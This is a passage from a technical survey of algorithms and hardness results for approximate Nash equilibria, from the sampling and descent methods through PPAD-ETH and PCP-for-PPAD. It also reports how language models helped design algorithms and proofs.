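Suppose we start from the top row. Both columns are best responses to it, and we choose the left one. The row player's best response is then the bottom row, so the row player mixes the two rows equally. Each player earns 1/2 but could earn 1 by switching, even though the bottom right cell is an equilibrium that gives both players the highest possible payoff.

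The method uses at most two actions per player. Feder, Nazerzadeh and Saberi showed in 2007 that guaranteeing an approximation error below 1/2 requires supports that grow with the number of actions. The hard games are large ones in which the two payoffs in each cell sum to 1 and every small set of one player's actions has a reply that wins against all of them. In any profile, one player earns at most 1/2. If the opponent uses only a few actions, that player could earn 1 by switching to the winning reply, a gain of at least 1/2.

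### Sampling from an equilibrium

Supports of logarithmic size are enough for any fixed ε, as Lipton, Markakis and Mehta proved in 2003. Take a game with n actions per player and an exact equilibrium (x\*, y\*). Draw k actions at random from x\*, allowing repeats, and let x be the strategy that plays each action as often as it appeared in the sample. An action drawn three times in twenty, for example, gets probability 0.15. Construct y from y\* in the same way. If k is at least 12 ln n / ε², some such pair (x, y) is an ε-equilibrium. A short proof goes as follows:

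1. The expected payoff of a given row against y is an average of k independent draws between 0 and 1, whose mean is the row's payoff against y\*. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, it differs from that mean by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e<sup>−kε²/2</sup>.
2. The same holds for each column against x. There are 2n rows and columns in total, so the probability that any of these averages is off by more than ε/2 is at most 4n·e<sup>−kε²/2</sup>. For k = 12 ln n / ε² this is 4/n<sup>5</sup>, which is below 1 when n is at least 2. Some pair of samples therefore gets all the averages right to within ε/2.
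3. Take such a pair. Every row in the sample is a best response to y\*, so all of them earn the same payoff v against y\*. Against y they earn at least v − ε/2, while no row earns more than v + ε/2. Every row in use is therefore within ε of a best response, and the same argument applies to the columns.

The pair is thus a well-supported ε-equilibrium, which is more than the theorem requires.

We can find the pair without knowing x\* and y\* by trying every pair of samples of size k and computing the regrets of each. There are at most n<sup>2k</sup> pairs, so the running time is n<sup>O(log n/ε²)</sup>. This is quasi-polynomial because the exponent grows only logarithmically with n.

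For n = 100 and ε = 0.1, however, k is about 5,500, far more than the number of actions. The constant 12 is larger than necessary, since the proof above works whenever k exceeds 2 ln(4n)/ε², but even that bound is about 1,200. With the constant 12 and ε = 0.1, k is smaller than n only when n exceeds about 11,000.

For n = 100, about 10<sup>430</sup> pairs of samples remain even if we treat samples that differ only in order as the same, whereas trying every pair of supports would take about 10<sup>60</sup> linear programs and would give an exact equilibrium. The theorem therefore does not provide a practical algorithm for a game of this size. It is important because it shows how the difficulty grows with n and suggests that a constant ε is much easier to achieve than a very small one.

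### Starting from a zero-sum game

In 2007 Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou combined sampling with linear programming to guarantee a regret of (3 − √5)/2 ≈ 0.382, plus an arbitrarily small error. Bosse, Byrka and Markakis reached the same number with a simpler method. Let R and C be the row and column players' payoff tables. They solve the zero-sum game in which the row player receives R − C, and call its equilibrium (x, y). The row player cannot raise the expected value of R − C by deviating from x. So any deviation that raises the row player's payoff in the original game raises the column player's payoff by at least as much.

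Suppose the row player has the larger regret in the original game, and call it g. If g is at most 0.382, we return (x, y). Otherwise, we move the row player to a best response b against y. This raises the column player's payoff by at least g, so the column player now earns at least g and has regret of at most 1 − g. Next, we move a share δ of the column player's probability from y to a best response against b. The column player's regret falls to at most (1 − δ)(1 − g). The row player's regret is at most δ, because b is still a best response to the unchanged part of the column player's strategy.

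The two bounds are equal at δ = (1 − g)/(2 − g), which gives a regret of 1/3 when g = 0.5. The number 0.382 comes from the worst case, where g itself equals (1 − g)/(2 − g). Bosse, Byrka and Markakis then used linear programming to refine the strategies and lowered this to 0.364.

### Descent to one third

Tsaknakis and Spirakis approached the problem by minimising the larger of the two players' regrets. Their algorithm starts from any pair of strategies and first makes the two regrets equal without raising the larger one. A linear program then finds the direction in which a small change to both strategies lowers the larger regret fastest. The algorithm takes a step in that direction and repeats until no direction gives a noticeable improvement.

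The function is not convex in both strategies together, so the descent can stall at a point that is not an equilibrium. But it cannot stall where the regret g is above 1/2. To see this, suppose both players begin to move towards best responses. A player's own move reduces their regret at rate g. The opponent's move can raise it at a rate of at most 1 − g, because regret can't exceed 1. The total rate of change is at most 1 − 2g, which is negative when g is above 1/2.

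When the descent stalls, the dual of the linear program certifies that no direction lowers the objective. It also gives weights ρ and 1 − ρ for the row and column players, and a best response for each player to the other's current strategy. If both players switch to these best responses, the row player earns at least g/ρ and the column player at least g/(1 − ρ). With equal weights, both earn at least 2g, so their regrets are at most 1 − 2g. The better of the old and new profiles then has a regret of at most 1/3.

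When the weights are unequal, one player's guaranteed payoff is lower, and comparing just these two profiles gives 0.382 again in the worst case. Tsaknakis and Spirakis therefore added profiles in which one player mixes the old strategy with the new one, which lowered the guarantee to 0.3393. As with the later descent algorithms, the guarantee also includes an error δ, which can be made arbitrarily small in time polynomial in 1/δ.

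This 2007 result remained the best known for fifteen years. Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis (2022), in *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for 1/3-Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games*, kept the descent but changed the steps after it. Their main addition was a best response to an equal mixture of two opponent strategies, the one where the descent stalled and the one from the dual. Using this response in further mixtures improved the guarantee to 1/3. A better proof cannot improve either guarantee, because for each algorithm there are games on which it does no better.

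### Below one third

Li and Li (2026), in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, use the same descent but construct the final candidates differently. They fix one player's strategy and choose the opponent's strategy that minimizes the larger of the two regrets, whereas a best response takes only one player's payoff into account. This is a linear program because, with one strategy fixed, every possible gain from deviating is linear in the other strategy. In the penalty kick, if we fix the goalkeeper's fair coin, the solution is for the kicker to shoot left with probability 2/5, which gives the exact equilibrium.

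The dual of this program again supplies a new strategy for the player whose strategy was fixed. The algorithm uses it as the starting point for a second round:

1. Run the descent until it stalls, and take the two dual strategies.
2. Fix each dual strategy in turn and solve for the opponent's strategy. This gives two candidate profiles and two new dual strategies.
3. Do the same with the new dual strategies, which gives two more candidates.
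4. Let each player mix their stalled strategy with their first dual strategy, and search for the pair of mixing probabilities with the smallest regret.
5. Return the best of the five candidates.

To prove the guarantee, Li and Li suppose that all five candidates have regrets above some number r. The properties of the linear programs then give inequalities in five unknowns, however many actions the game has. Computer checks in exact arithmetic show that these inequalities have no solution for any r between about 0.30954 and 1/3, so the algorithm guarantees a regret of at most about 0.30954. It is not known whether any game forces a regret this high.

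Li and Li began this work after Davit Gondauri sent them a preprint with a guarantee of 1/3 − 7.5 × 10<sup>−45</sup>. In *Breaking the One-Player Extension Barrier*, Tang, Ding and Fang (2026) cite a more recent figure of 0.30919, also by Gondauri. Li and Li leave open whether a guarantee below 0.3 is possible.

In symmetric two-player games, both players have the same actions and get the same payoff for using a given action against another. For these games, *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (Jaillet and Farina, 2026) gets below 1/3, to 1 − 1/√2 ≈ 0.293, by solving a series of zero-sum games instead of using descent. Let A(i, k) be the payoff from using action i against action k. In the first zero-sum game, one player picks two actions i and j, the other picks k, and the first receives A(i, k) − A(k, j). Let v be the value of this game.

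If x is the second player's optimal strategy, no action earns over v more against x than x earns against any action. In particular, no action earns over v more against x than x does, so if both players of the original game use x, their regret is at most v. Alternatively, both can use a, the distribution of i in the first player's optimal strategy. Let b be the distribution of j in that strategy. For every k, a earns at least v more against k than k earns against b. Drawing k from a shows that a earns at least v more against itself than against b, and drawing k from b shows that a earns at least v against b. So a earns at least 2v against itself and has a regret of at most 1 − 2v. The better of x and a therefore has a regret of at most 1/3.

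To improve the guarantee, Jaillet and Farina repair the strategy *a*. They take the actions that do nearly best against *a* and solve the zero-sum game restricted to those actions. If the value of that game is high enough, the row player's optimal strategy is good enough to return. If not, the column player's optimal strategy limits what these actions can earn, and mixing a little of it into *a* lowers the best payoff from deviating. One repair brings the guarantee to 0.323, thirteen bring it to 0.3, and further repairs bring it closer to 0.293. Finding an exact equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy is still PPAD-complete in these games.

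### Three or more players

The usual way to handle more players is to add them one at a time. Suppose that we can find an α-equilibrium of any game with r players. Given a game with r + 1 players, we proceed as follows:

1. Fix any action s of the last player, and find an α-equilibrium of the game that remains for the others.
2. Find the last player's best response b to their strategies.
3. Let the last player use s with probability θ = 1/(2 − α) and b otherwise.

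Each of the other players has a regret of at most α against s and at most 1 against b, which averages to at most θα + (1 − θ) = θ. The last player has regret only when playing s, which happens with probability θ, so their regret is also at most θ. A guarantee of α for r players therefore gives a guarantee of 1/(2 − α) for r + 1 players.

For a single player, a best response is an exact equilibrium, so α = 0. Adding a second player gives α = 1/2, by the same construction as the three-step method. Three players give 2/3, four give 3/4, and m players give 1 − 1/m. As the table shows, a better starting point helps little as players are added.

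| Players | Starting from one player | Starting from 0.3095 for two | Starting from 1/2 for three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.310 | |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.592 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.750 | 0.710 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.775 | 0.750 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.894 | 0.889 |

The last column starts from an algorithm in *Discovering Expert-Level Nash Equilibrium Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Li and Deng, 2025; published in *Nature Communications* in 2026). It guarantees 1/2 for three players, again plus an arbitrarily small error. The best earlier guarantee was 0.6, obtained by extending the two-player 1/3 algorithm to three players.

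The descent method has the same problem. When all m players move towards best responses, each of a player's m − 1 opponents can raise that player's regret at a rate of up to 1 − g. The total rate of change is at most (m − 1) − mg, so the regret is guaranteed to fall only when g is above 1 − 1/m.

Tang and colleagues prove that the one-player rule can never do better than 1 − 1/(m − c), where the constant c depends only on the starting point. Their algorithm alternates between descent and repair. When the descent stalls, the algorithm moves players towards the deviations given by the dual, but gives less new weight to players whom earlier repairs moved a lot. A repair may temporarily raise the regret, so the proof tracks a combination of the regret and the accumulated weights. For large enough m, the algorithm guarantees 1 − σ/m for any fixed σ below about 1.5867.

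This is a theoretical advance, but the guarantee still tends to 1. The running time is also polynomial only in the size of the payoff table, which grows exponentially with the number of players. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that, if End-of-Line takes nearly exponential time, no single guarantee below 1 can hold for every number of players.

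### The part language models played

A language model designed the three-player algorithm using LegoNE, a system built by Li and colleagues that consists of a small programming language and an analyser. The programming language provides operations that earlier researchers used, such as finding a best response, mixing strategies or running a descent. The model proposes an algorithm made of these operations, the analyser computes the regret it guarantees, and the model uses the result to try again.

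In the three-step method, for example, no row earns more than row k against column j, by definition. This holds for every row of every possible game, but the analyser keeps only the comparisons between strategies that the algorithm itself constructs. It then replaces each payoff with an unknown number between 0 and 1 and looks for the largest regret that satisfies all the resulting inequalities. The payoffs of any real game satisfy these inequalities, so this maximum is a valid guarantee for all games. For the three-step method, it is 1/2. The analyser also reproduced the published guarantees of eight other algorithms, each within 80 seconds.

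In one experiment, Li and colleagues gave the model only the operations available before 2007. Within two rounds it produced a two-player algorithm that matched the 1/3 guarantee from 2022. The 2022 result may have been in the model's training data, although the model's algorithm had a different structure. The model reached its three-player result in eleven rounds, and training data can't explain that result because no such algorithm previously existed. Of the seven different three-player algorithms it proposed, only the first added a player to a two-player method.

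In those experiments, people chose the operations and wrote the analyser. In the later work on two players, OpenAI's Codex did more of the research. Li and Li report that it proposed and refined the algorithm, developed the proof and wrote the programs that check the arithmetic. They say the proof is already more complex than they could reliably handle unaided. They also spent a long time with Codex trying to reach a guarantee below 0.3, but the proofs grew too complicated to complete.

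In *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, Golowich (2026) used GPT-5.6 to prove that the sampling method's running time is close to optimal, assuming conjectures about PPAD.

### Well-supported equilibria and sums over pairs

The guarantees are weaker if every action in use has to be nearly a best response. The three-step method can use actions that are far from it. In the penalty kick, it has the goalkeeper dive left half the time against a kicker who always shoots right, and diving left earns 2/3 less than diving right. Deleting bad actions, as in the conversion by Chen and colleagues, does not help either, because it would turn a regret of 0.3095 into ε ≈ 1.57, which guarantees nothing.

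Researchers therefore had to design separate algorithms. Jaillet and Farina list the guarantees for two-player games: 2/3 by Kontogiannis and Spirakis in 2010, then 0.6608 and 0.6528, and finally 1/2 by Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis in 2023. For symmetric games, researchers had had a guarantee arbitrarily close to 1/2 since 2014.

In polymatrix games, a player's payoff is a sum over separate two-player games, and the guaranteed regret does not drift towards 1 as the number of players grows. If we scale each player's total payoff to lie between 0 and 1, a polynomial-time algorithm guarantees a regret arbitrarily close to 1/2 for any number of players. Deng and colleagues credit this result to Deligkas, Fearnley, Savani and Spirakis, who extended the descent method to these games. Expected payoffs contain no products of the opponents' probabilities, so opponents who all change their strategies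 at once affect a player's regret as a single opponent would. The rate of change is again at most 1 − 2g, so the descent cannot stall at a regret above 1/2.

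## Where approximation itself becomes hard

The best polynomial-time algorithm for two-player games guarantees a regret of about 0.31, while the PPAD reduction described earlier needs an error as small as 2<sup>−4n</sup>. Later results settle much of the range in between, where the difficulty depends on the number of players and on whether ε shrinks as the game grows.

### Errors that shrink as the game grows

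An algorithm that ran in time polynomial in both the size of the game and 1/ε would be very useful, because halving the error would multiply the work by only a constant. The reduction of Daskalakis and colleagues does not rule out such an algorithm, because it uses ε = 2<sup>−4n</sup>, which makes 1/ε exponentially large and so allows the algorithm exponential time. Chen, Deng and Teng showed that no such algorithm exists unless every problem in PPAD is in P. They proved that finding an ε-equilibrium of a two-player game with n actions per player is PPAD-complete even when ε is 1/n or any other fixed power of 1/n.

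The earlier proof works only for tiny errors because it requires reading n binary digits from each coordinate of the cube. Chen and colleagues fold the cube into a space that has many more dimensions but is only eight cells wide in each direction. This space still has exponentially many cells, but three binary digits per coordinate are enough to identify a cell.

The averaging step has to change too, because a lattice of sample points in n dimensions would be exponentially large. The reduction instead samples about n³ points along a short diagonal line. Each coordinate crosses at most one cell boundary along that line, so only about n of the points are unreliable.

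Adding bad actions extends the hardness result to other powers of n. Suppose the problem is hard for games with m actions and ε = m<sup>−6</sup>. If we give each player bad actions until there are n = m<sup>12</sup>, the same ε equals 1/√n. The players can play the bad actions only with small probability in an ε-equilibrium, so the enlarged game is essentially as hard as the original. Payoffs of 0 and 1 are enough for this kind of hardness, a result Deng and colleagues credit to Chen, Teng and Valiant.

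### Random changes to the payoffs

Spielman and Teng showed that small random changes to the numbers in a linear program make the simplex algorithm fast on average, despite its exponential worst case. The Lemke–Howson algorithm works in a similar way, so one might hope that small random changes to a game's payoffs would make it fast on average too.

The hardness result for ε = 1/n also limits algorithms for randomly perturbed games. Suppose we change every payoff at random by at most σ. This shifts each expected payoff by at most σ, so an exact equilibrium of the new game has regret at most 2σ in the original. If an algorithm solved the perturbed games in average time polynomial in n and 1/σ, setting σ = 1/(2n) would give a (1/n)-equilibrium of any game in polynomial average time. Chen and colleagues conclude that no such algorithm exists unless randomised polynomial-time algorithms can solve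 every problem in PPAD.

With σ = 0.05, the same argument would give only a 0.1-equilibrium, which might be easy to find. Boodaghians, Brakensiek, Hopkins and Rubinstein used a different method in 2020 to prove that finding an exact equilibrium remains PPAD-hard, under randomised reductions, even after random changes of some constant size.

However, games with entirely random payoffs are easy. Bárány, Vempala and Vetta showed that such games usually have an equilibrium with very small supports, so trying small supports finds one quickly.

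### Why a fixed error needs a finer hypothesis

For a fixed ε, such as 0.01, the sampling method finds an ε-equilibrium of a two-player game in time n<sup>O(log n)</sup>. If this problem were PPAD-complete, we could turn any End-of-Line instance into a game of polynomial size and solve the game by sampling, so every problem in PPAD would have a quasi-polynomial algorithm. Ignoring constants in the exponent, such an algorithm would take about 10<sup>120</sup> steps on an input of size one million, while an exponential algorithm would take about 10<sup>301,030</sup>. Few researchers expect such a speedup for all of PPAD, so few expect the fixed-ε problem to be PPAD-complete.

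It could still be too hard for a polynomial-time algorithm. To show this, we need a hypothesis about how much time End-of-Line takes, since the assumption that PPAD differs from P says only that no polynomial is enough. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein (2015), in *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?*, proposed one, now called PPAD-ETH: if the circuits S and P have total size n, solving End-of-Line takes time

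2<sup>Ω̃(n)</sup>, meaning at least 2<sup>n/(log n)<sup>c</sup></sup> for some constant c.

PPAD-ETH is named after the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), a similar hypothesis about satisfiability. The lower bounds for algorithms that can only query S and P give PPAD-ETH some support.

### A game with 2<sup>√n</sup> actions

A proof of quasi-polynomial hardness has to reduce End-of-Line to an unusually large game. If End-of-Line takes time 2<sup>n</sup> and the game has N = 2<sup>√n</sup> actions per player, then the lower bound is 2<sup>n</sup> = N<sup>log N</sup>, which matches the running time of the sampling method. A game of polynomial size would imply that approximation takes exponential time, but the sampling method is faster than that. With 2<sup>n</sup> actions per player, the lower bound would only be linear in N, which is trivial.

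Babichenko and colleagues get a game of the right size by "birthday repetition", a technique that Aaronson, Impagliazzo and Moshkovitz had introduced. They start from a polymatrix game whose players form two sides. Each has two actions and plays against three players on the other side. With 10,000 players per side, the construction works roughly as follows:

1. Divide each side into 100 blocks of 100 players, and let one player of the new game represent each side.
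2. An action of a representative names one block and chooses an action for everyone in it, so there are 100 · 2<sup>100</sup> actions.
3. When the representatives have named their blocks, they receive the payoffs from the small games between those two blocks.

Each block takes part in 300 small games, spread over 100 opposing blocks, so it shares about three games with each opposing block on average. Two fairly small blocks are therefore likely to share a game, much as a fairly small group is likely to include two people with the same birthday. If the blocks were much smaller, most pairs would share no game, and the payoffs would contain little information about the original.

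As in the PPAD reduction, a side game makes the representatives spread their probability almost evenly. Here the side game is Althöfer's hide-and-seek game, in which one representative hides in a block and the other searches half of the blocks at once.

A representative's regret is an average over the players they represent, so if 1% of those players chose as badly as possible, it would rise by only about 0.01. We therefore need an original game in which it is hard to find even a profile that leaves most players nearly satisfied. In an (ε, δ)-weak equilibrium, a fraction δ of the players may have regrets above ε. Babichenko and colleagues conjectured that finding one is hard for some fixed ε and δ, and used this conjecture and PPAD-ETH to prove the quasi-polynomial lower bound for two players.

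### Rubinstein's theorem

One year later, Rubinstein (2016) proved the lower bound from PPAD-ETH alone in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*. Under this assumption, finding an ε-equilibrium for some constant ε > 0 takes time n<sup>(log n)<sup>1−o(1)</sup></sup>, where o(1) tends to zero as n grows. The sampling method is therefore close to optimal, and no polynomial-time algorithm can find an ε-equilibrium for every fixed ε > 0.

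His proof first constructs a Brouwer function whose fixed points are hard to find even if we ignore a small fraction of the coordinates. In older constructions, the lines of the End-of-Line graph ran between neighbouring points, so most coordinates did not change from one vertex to the next. A point could therefore have nearly all its coordinates right without being near the end of a line.

Rubinstein places the vertices far apart with an error-correcting code. One such code records, for each subset of the bits, whether it contains an odd number of ones. For two bits and the subsets {}, {1}, {2} and {1, 2}, the string 10 becomes 0101 and 11 becomes 0110. The strings differ in one bit, but half the entries of their codes differ. (This code is exponentially long, so the proof needs a more economical one.)

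The second step turns the function f into a game between Alice and Bob, whose strategies each represent a point. Alice wants her point to match Bob's, and Bob wants his to match f applied to Alice's. Both are satisfied only at a fixed point. But with 2<sup>√n</sup> actions, a single action can carry only about √n bits, so each coordinate of f must be computable from about √n coordinates of the input. An error-correcting code makes this harder, because every entry of a codeword depends on many bits of the original string.

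Two devices solve the problem:

- Rubinstein rewrites End-of-Line so that each step changes only a constant number of bits. His code is linear, so the difference between the codes of two strings is the code of their difference. This difference is zero almost everywhere, and a few bits determine it. We can therefore update any entry of the code without reading the rest.
- Some strings are not legal vertices of the rewritten graph. He attaches to each vertex a probabilistically checkable proof that it is legal, written so that a reader can verify it by looking at a small random part.

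Such proofs normally serve to reject false statements, but a total search problem has none to reject, because every input has a solution. When the point is far from every legal vertex, the function therefore moves it by a fixed default step, so no fixed point can arise there.

The theorem gives no useful value for ε, and tracing the constants through the proof would give a tiny number. It does not rule out a polynomial-time algorithm for ε = 0.1. The complexity of the two-player problem is unknown for ε between Rubinstein's constant and the best current guarantee.

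### A PCP theorem for PPAD

Rubinstein had bypassed the conjecture about nearly satisfied players, but it remained open. In its original form, it states that for some fixed ε and δ, it is PPAD-hard to find values for a generalized circuit that satisfy all but a fraction δ of the gates to within ε. The conjecture also requires the reduction to be quasilinear, so that an End-of-Line instance of size n becomes a circuit with at most n(log n)<sup>c</sup> gates. Without this condition, the conjecture and PPAD-ETH together would not give strong bounds on running time.

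The "PCP" in PCP-for-PPAD stands for probabilistically checkable proofs. We can test a proposed solution by picking gates at random and checking only their inputs and outputs. If more than 1% of the gates fail, 300 random checks have less than a 5% chance of missing every failure, however large the circuit is.

Over the following decade, researchers assumed the conjecture in their proofs. In *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles*, Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2026) object that the conjecture might be false, or might be unnecessary, as it had been for two-player games. They answer the second objection with a market in which buyers spend fixed budgets and each gets a bundle worth at least 1 − δ times the best they could afford. A polynomial-time method is known for δ = 1/2. For a broad class of such markets, they prove that finding equilibrium prices is PPAD-hard for some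 constant δ if and only if the conjecture holds.

An internal OpenAI model then proved the conjecture in *A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD* (September 2026), part of the *OpenAI Math Collection*. OpenAI released this and 721 other manuscripts on 6 October, and together they solve 372 open problems, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026).

The market result therefore no longer needs an unproved conjecture, and neither do several others from the same year:

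- *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) shows that equilibria of Hylland–Zeckhauser markets are PPAD-hard to find even with a constant error.
- *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) has a similar theorem for games that move between states.
- *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) used the conjecture for one of its main theorems.

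The original birthday-repetition argument now also gives a second proof that two-player approximation takes quasi-polynomial time under PPAD-ETH.

The theorem cannot hold for every ε. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026) show in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* that a polynomial-time algorithm satisfies all the gates when ε is at least 1/6. Below 1/6, satisfying all of them is PPAD-complete.

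### How the time depends on ε

The sampling method takes time N<sup>O(log N/ε²)</sup> in a game with N actions per player, so halving ε roughly quadruples the exponent. Birthday repetition proves only that the exponent must grow in proportion to 1/ε. Golowich closes this gap in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*. He shows that if ε tends to zero more slowly than 1/√N, no algorithm takes time

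N<sup>(log N/ε²)<sup>1−c</sup></sup> for any fixed c > 0.

His proof assumes PPAD-ETH and PCP-for-PPAD, so only PPAD-ETH remains unproved.

The weaker bound comes from the size of the blocks. Suppose each side has m players, grouped into blocks of k. If k is much smaller than √m, two random blocks share only about k²/m small games, so an error of ε in the two-player game hides the answer to the original problem unless k²/m is at least about ε. Since log N is about k, m can be about (log N)²/ε. The original problem takes about 2<sup>m</sup> time, which is N<sup>log N/ε</sup>.

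Golowich gives one representative a few large blocks and the other many small ones, so that any two blocks still share a constant number of games. A large block of size h would normally need 2<sup>h</sup> actions. He keeps only about 2<sup>t</sup> of them, where t is the size of the small blocks, and he chooses them so that their mixtures can still represent every combination of strategies on a reduced scale. The scale shrinks only to about t/√m, compared with t²/m for ordinary blocks of size t. Setting t/√m equal to ε makes m about (log N)²/ε², which gives the stronger bound.

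### The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis

ETH states that for some c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT (satisfiability for formulas made of clauses with three variables each) takes time at least 2<sup>cn</sup> on formulas with n variables. Two AI systems independently refuted it in October 2026. OpenAI announced its proof on 26 October. According to the provenance statement in Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both companies also have proofs in Lean, a computer proof checker.

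Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as a polynomial times

2<sup>O(n log log n/√(log n))</sup>.

The saving is small. If the hidden constant is 1 and logarithms are base 2, the exponent is 1.05n for a thousand variables, which is no saving. It is about 0.97n for a million variables and about 0.84n for a trillion.

The algorithm is much less practical than this suggests. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, using the paper's own parameters, that the algorithm tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Lance Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the standard method for solving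 satisfiability problems in practice.

The refutation nevertheless removes the premise of every theorem that assumes ETH. The main equilibrium result affected concerns welfare, the sum of the players' payoffs. Sampling from the equilibrium with the highest welfare nearly preserves each player's payoff, so a quasi-polynomial search also finds an ε-equilibrium with nearly the same welfare. *Approximating the best Nash equilibrium* proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can do this if ETH holds.

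The proof, however, shows that such an algorithm would solve SAT in roughly 2<sup>√n</sup> time. For a million variables, that exponent is a thousand, whereas the new algorithm's is close to a million. We can therefore replace ETH with the weaker assumption that SAT has no algorithm as fast as 2<sup>√n</sup>, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The new algorithm does not refute this assumption. Earlier evidence is also unaffected, because it rests on the difficulty of finding a small hidden clique, a group of mutually connected vertices, in a random graph.

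Golowich has a second theorem that assumes ETH, about free games, in which two cooperating players answer independently chosen questions without communicating. The task is to estimate their best chance of winning. His proof uses ETH only to rule out algorithms that take time 2<sup>O(m<sup>1−η</sup>)</sup> for some fixed η > 0 on a related constraint problem with m variables on each side. The new algorithm is slower than that, so a weaker hypothesis would also suffice here.

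Rubinstein's theorem assumes PPAD-ETH, which has not been refuted. The new algorithm applies to End-of-Line because we can write "x is an end of a line" as a formula with about one variable per gate, and then search for a satisfying assignment. A version of PPAD-ETH that required 2<sup>cn</sup> steps would therefore now be false. But as Deng and colleagues note, the original 2<sup>Ω̃(n)</sup> form already allows the exponent to be smaller than n by a power of log n, and the new algorithm reduces the exponent by less than a factor of √(log n).

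### Tight thresholds for games on networks

When there are many players and each interacts with only a few others, no quasi-polynomial algorithm is known for a fixed ε, so finding an ε-approximate equilibrium could be PPAD-complete. Rubinstein proved that it is for polymatrix games, but only for some tiny unspecified ε. Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2022) point out in *PURE-CIRCUIT* that his result would still allow a fast algorithm for ε = 0.001, which would satisfy almost any practical need. They prove hardness for much larger constants using a simpler PPAD-complete problem.

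A Pure-Circuit instance is a circuit that may contain loops. Each node gets the value 0, 1 or ⊥, where ⊥ means "neither". Two kinds of gate are enough:

- NAND outputs 1 if at least one input is 0, and 0 if both inputs are 1. Otherwise, any output is allowed.
- PURIFY has one input and two outputs. It copies a 0 or a 1 to both outputs. If the input is ⊥, at least one output must be 0 or 1.

The PURIFY gate prevents us from solving the problem trivially by assigning ⊥ almost everywhere. A tree of PURIFY gates turns an unreliable value into many copies, most of which are proper bits. This replaces the averaging that older proofs used because comparisons near a tie gave meaningless digits.

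The gates impose such weak constraints that a game can simulate them even with large errors. In the following polymatrix game, each node is a player with actions 0 and 1. A player who always plays 0 or always plays 1 represents that bit, and a player who mixes represents ⊥.

| Output player | Payoff from action 0 | Payoff from action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| NAND | 1/6 for each input player who plays 1 | 1/2 for each input player who plays 0 |
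| PURIFY, first output | 1/3 if the input player plays 0 | 1 if the input player plays 1 |
| PURIFY, second output | 1 if the input player plays 0 | 1/3 if the input player plays 1 |

In a well-supported ε-equilibrium with ε below 1/3, players mix only if their two actions earn within ε of each other. If both inputs of a NAND gate are 1, the output player earns 1/3 from action 0 and nothing from action 1, so they must play 0. If one input is 0, action 1 earns at least 1/3 more than action 0, whatever the other input is, so they must play 1.

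For PURIFY, let p be the input player's probability of playing 1. By choosing 1 over 0, the first output player gains (4p − 1)/3 and the second gains (4p − 3)/3. The first gain is below 1/3 in absolute value only when p is between 0 and 1/2, and the second only when p is between 1/2 and 1. These ranges don't overlap, so the two players can never both mix, and at least one output is a proper bit.

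Finding a well-supported ε-equilibrium is therefore PPAD-hard for every ε below 1/3, even with two actions per player. Deligkas and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm for ε = 1/3, so the threshold is exact. For ordinary ε-equilibria of these games, they left a wide gap between the hardness result, which holds for ε below 0.088, and the algorithm, which achieves ε = 1/3. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos have since improved the guarantees for several kinds of game, including polymatrix games.

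Graphical games are harder, because a player's payoff can depend on combinations of the neighbours' actions. According to Deng and colleagues, later reductions from Pure-Circuit show that finding an ε-equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every ε below 1/2, even with two actions per player. If everyone tosses a fair coin, each player's regret is half the difference between the payoffs of the two actions, which is at most 1/2. Tossing a coin requires no knowledge of the game, yet it already gives the best guarantee we can expect from a polynomial-time algorithm. For well-supported equilibria, the problem is hard for every ε below 1.

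### Any fixed error, with enough players

In normal-form games, the guarantees from the previous section approach 1 as players are added. Deng and colleagues prove that, under PPAD-ETH, this is unavoidable because for every fixed ε below 1, there is a number of players for which finding an ε-equilibrium takes quasi-polynomial time.

They start from a game G in which a δ-equilibrium is hard to find, for some small δ, and build a game with C players in which even a very poor equilibrium reveals one. If G has two players, an action in the new game is a list of t pairs, each consisting of a row and a column of G. All C players submit their lists at once. Each list starts with a weight of 1, and the payoff rule then runs t rounds of filtering:

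1. In round s, take the s-th pair from every list. The weighted frequencies of the rows and columns give a mixed strategy for each player of G.
2. Score each pair by how well its row and column do against those strategies, averaged over the two.
3. Reduce the weights of the lists with the lowest-scoring pairs until the total weight has fallen by a fixed percentage.

A player earns 1 if their list still has its full weight after the last round, and 0 otherwise. Suppose δ = 0.01 and each round removes 0.25% of the remaining weight. After 1,197 rounds, less than 5% of the weight is left, so the average payoff cannot exceed 0.05, whatever the players do.

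To extract an equilibrium of G from a profile of the new game, we average the players' mixed strategies and run the same filter on the result. We stop at the first round in which at least 99.5% of the weight is on pairs that score within 0.002 of the maximum. Almost every row and column in use is then close to a best response, and each of the two mixed strategies has regret at most 0.005 + 2 · 0.002 = 0.009.

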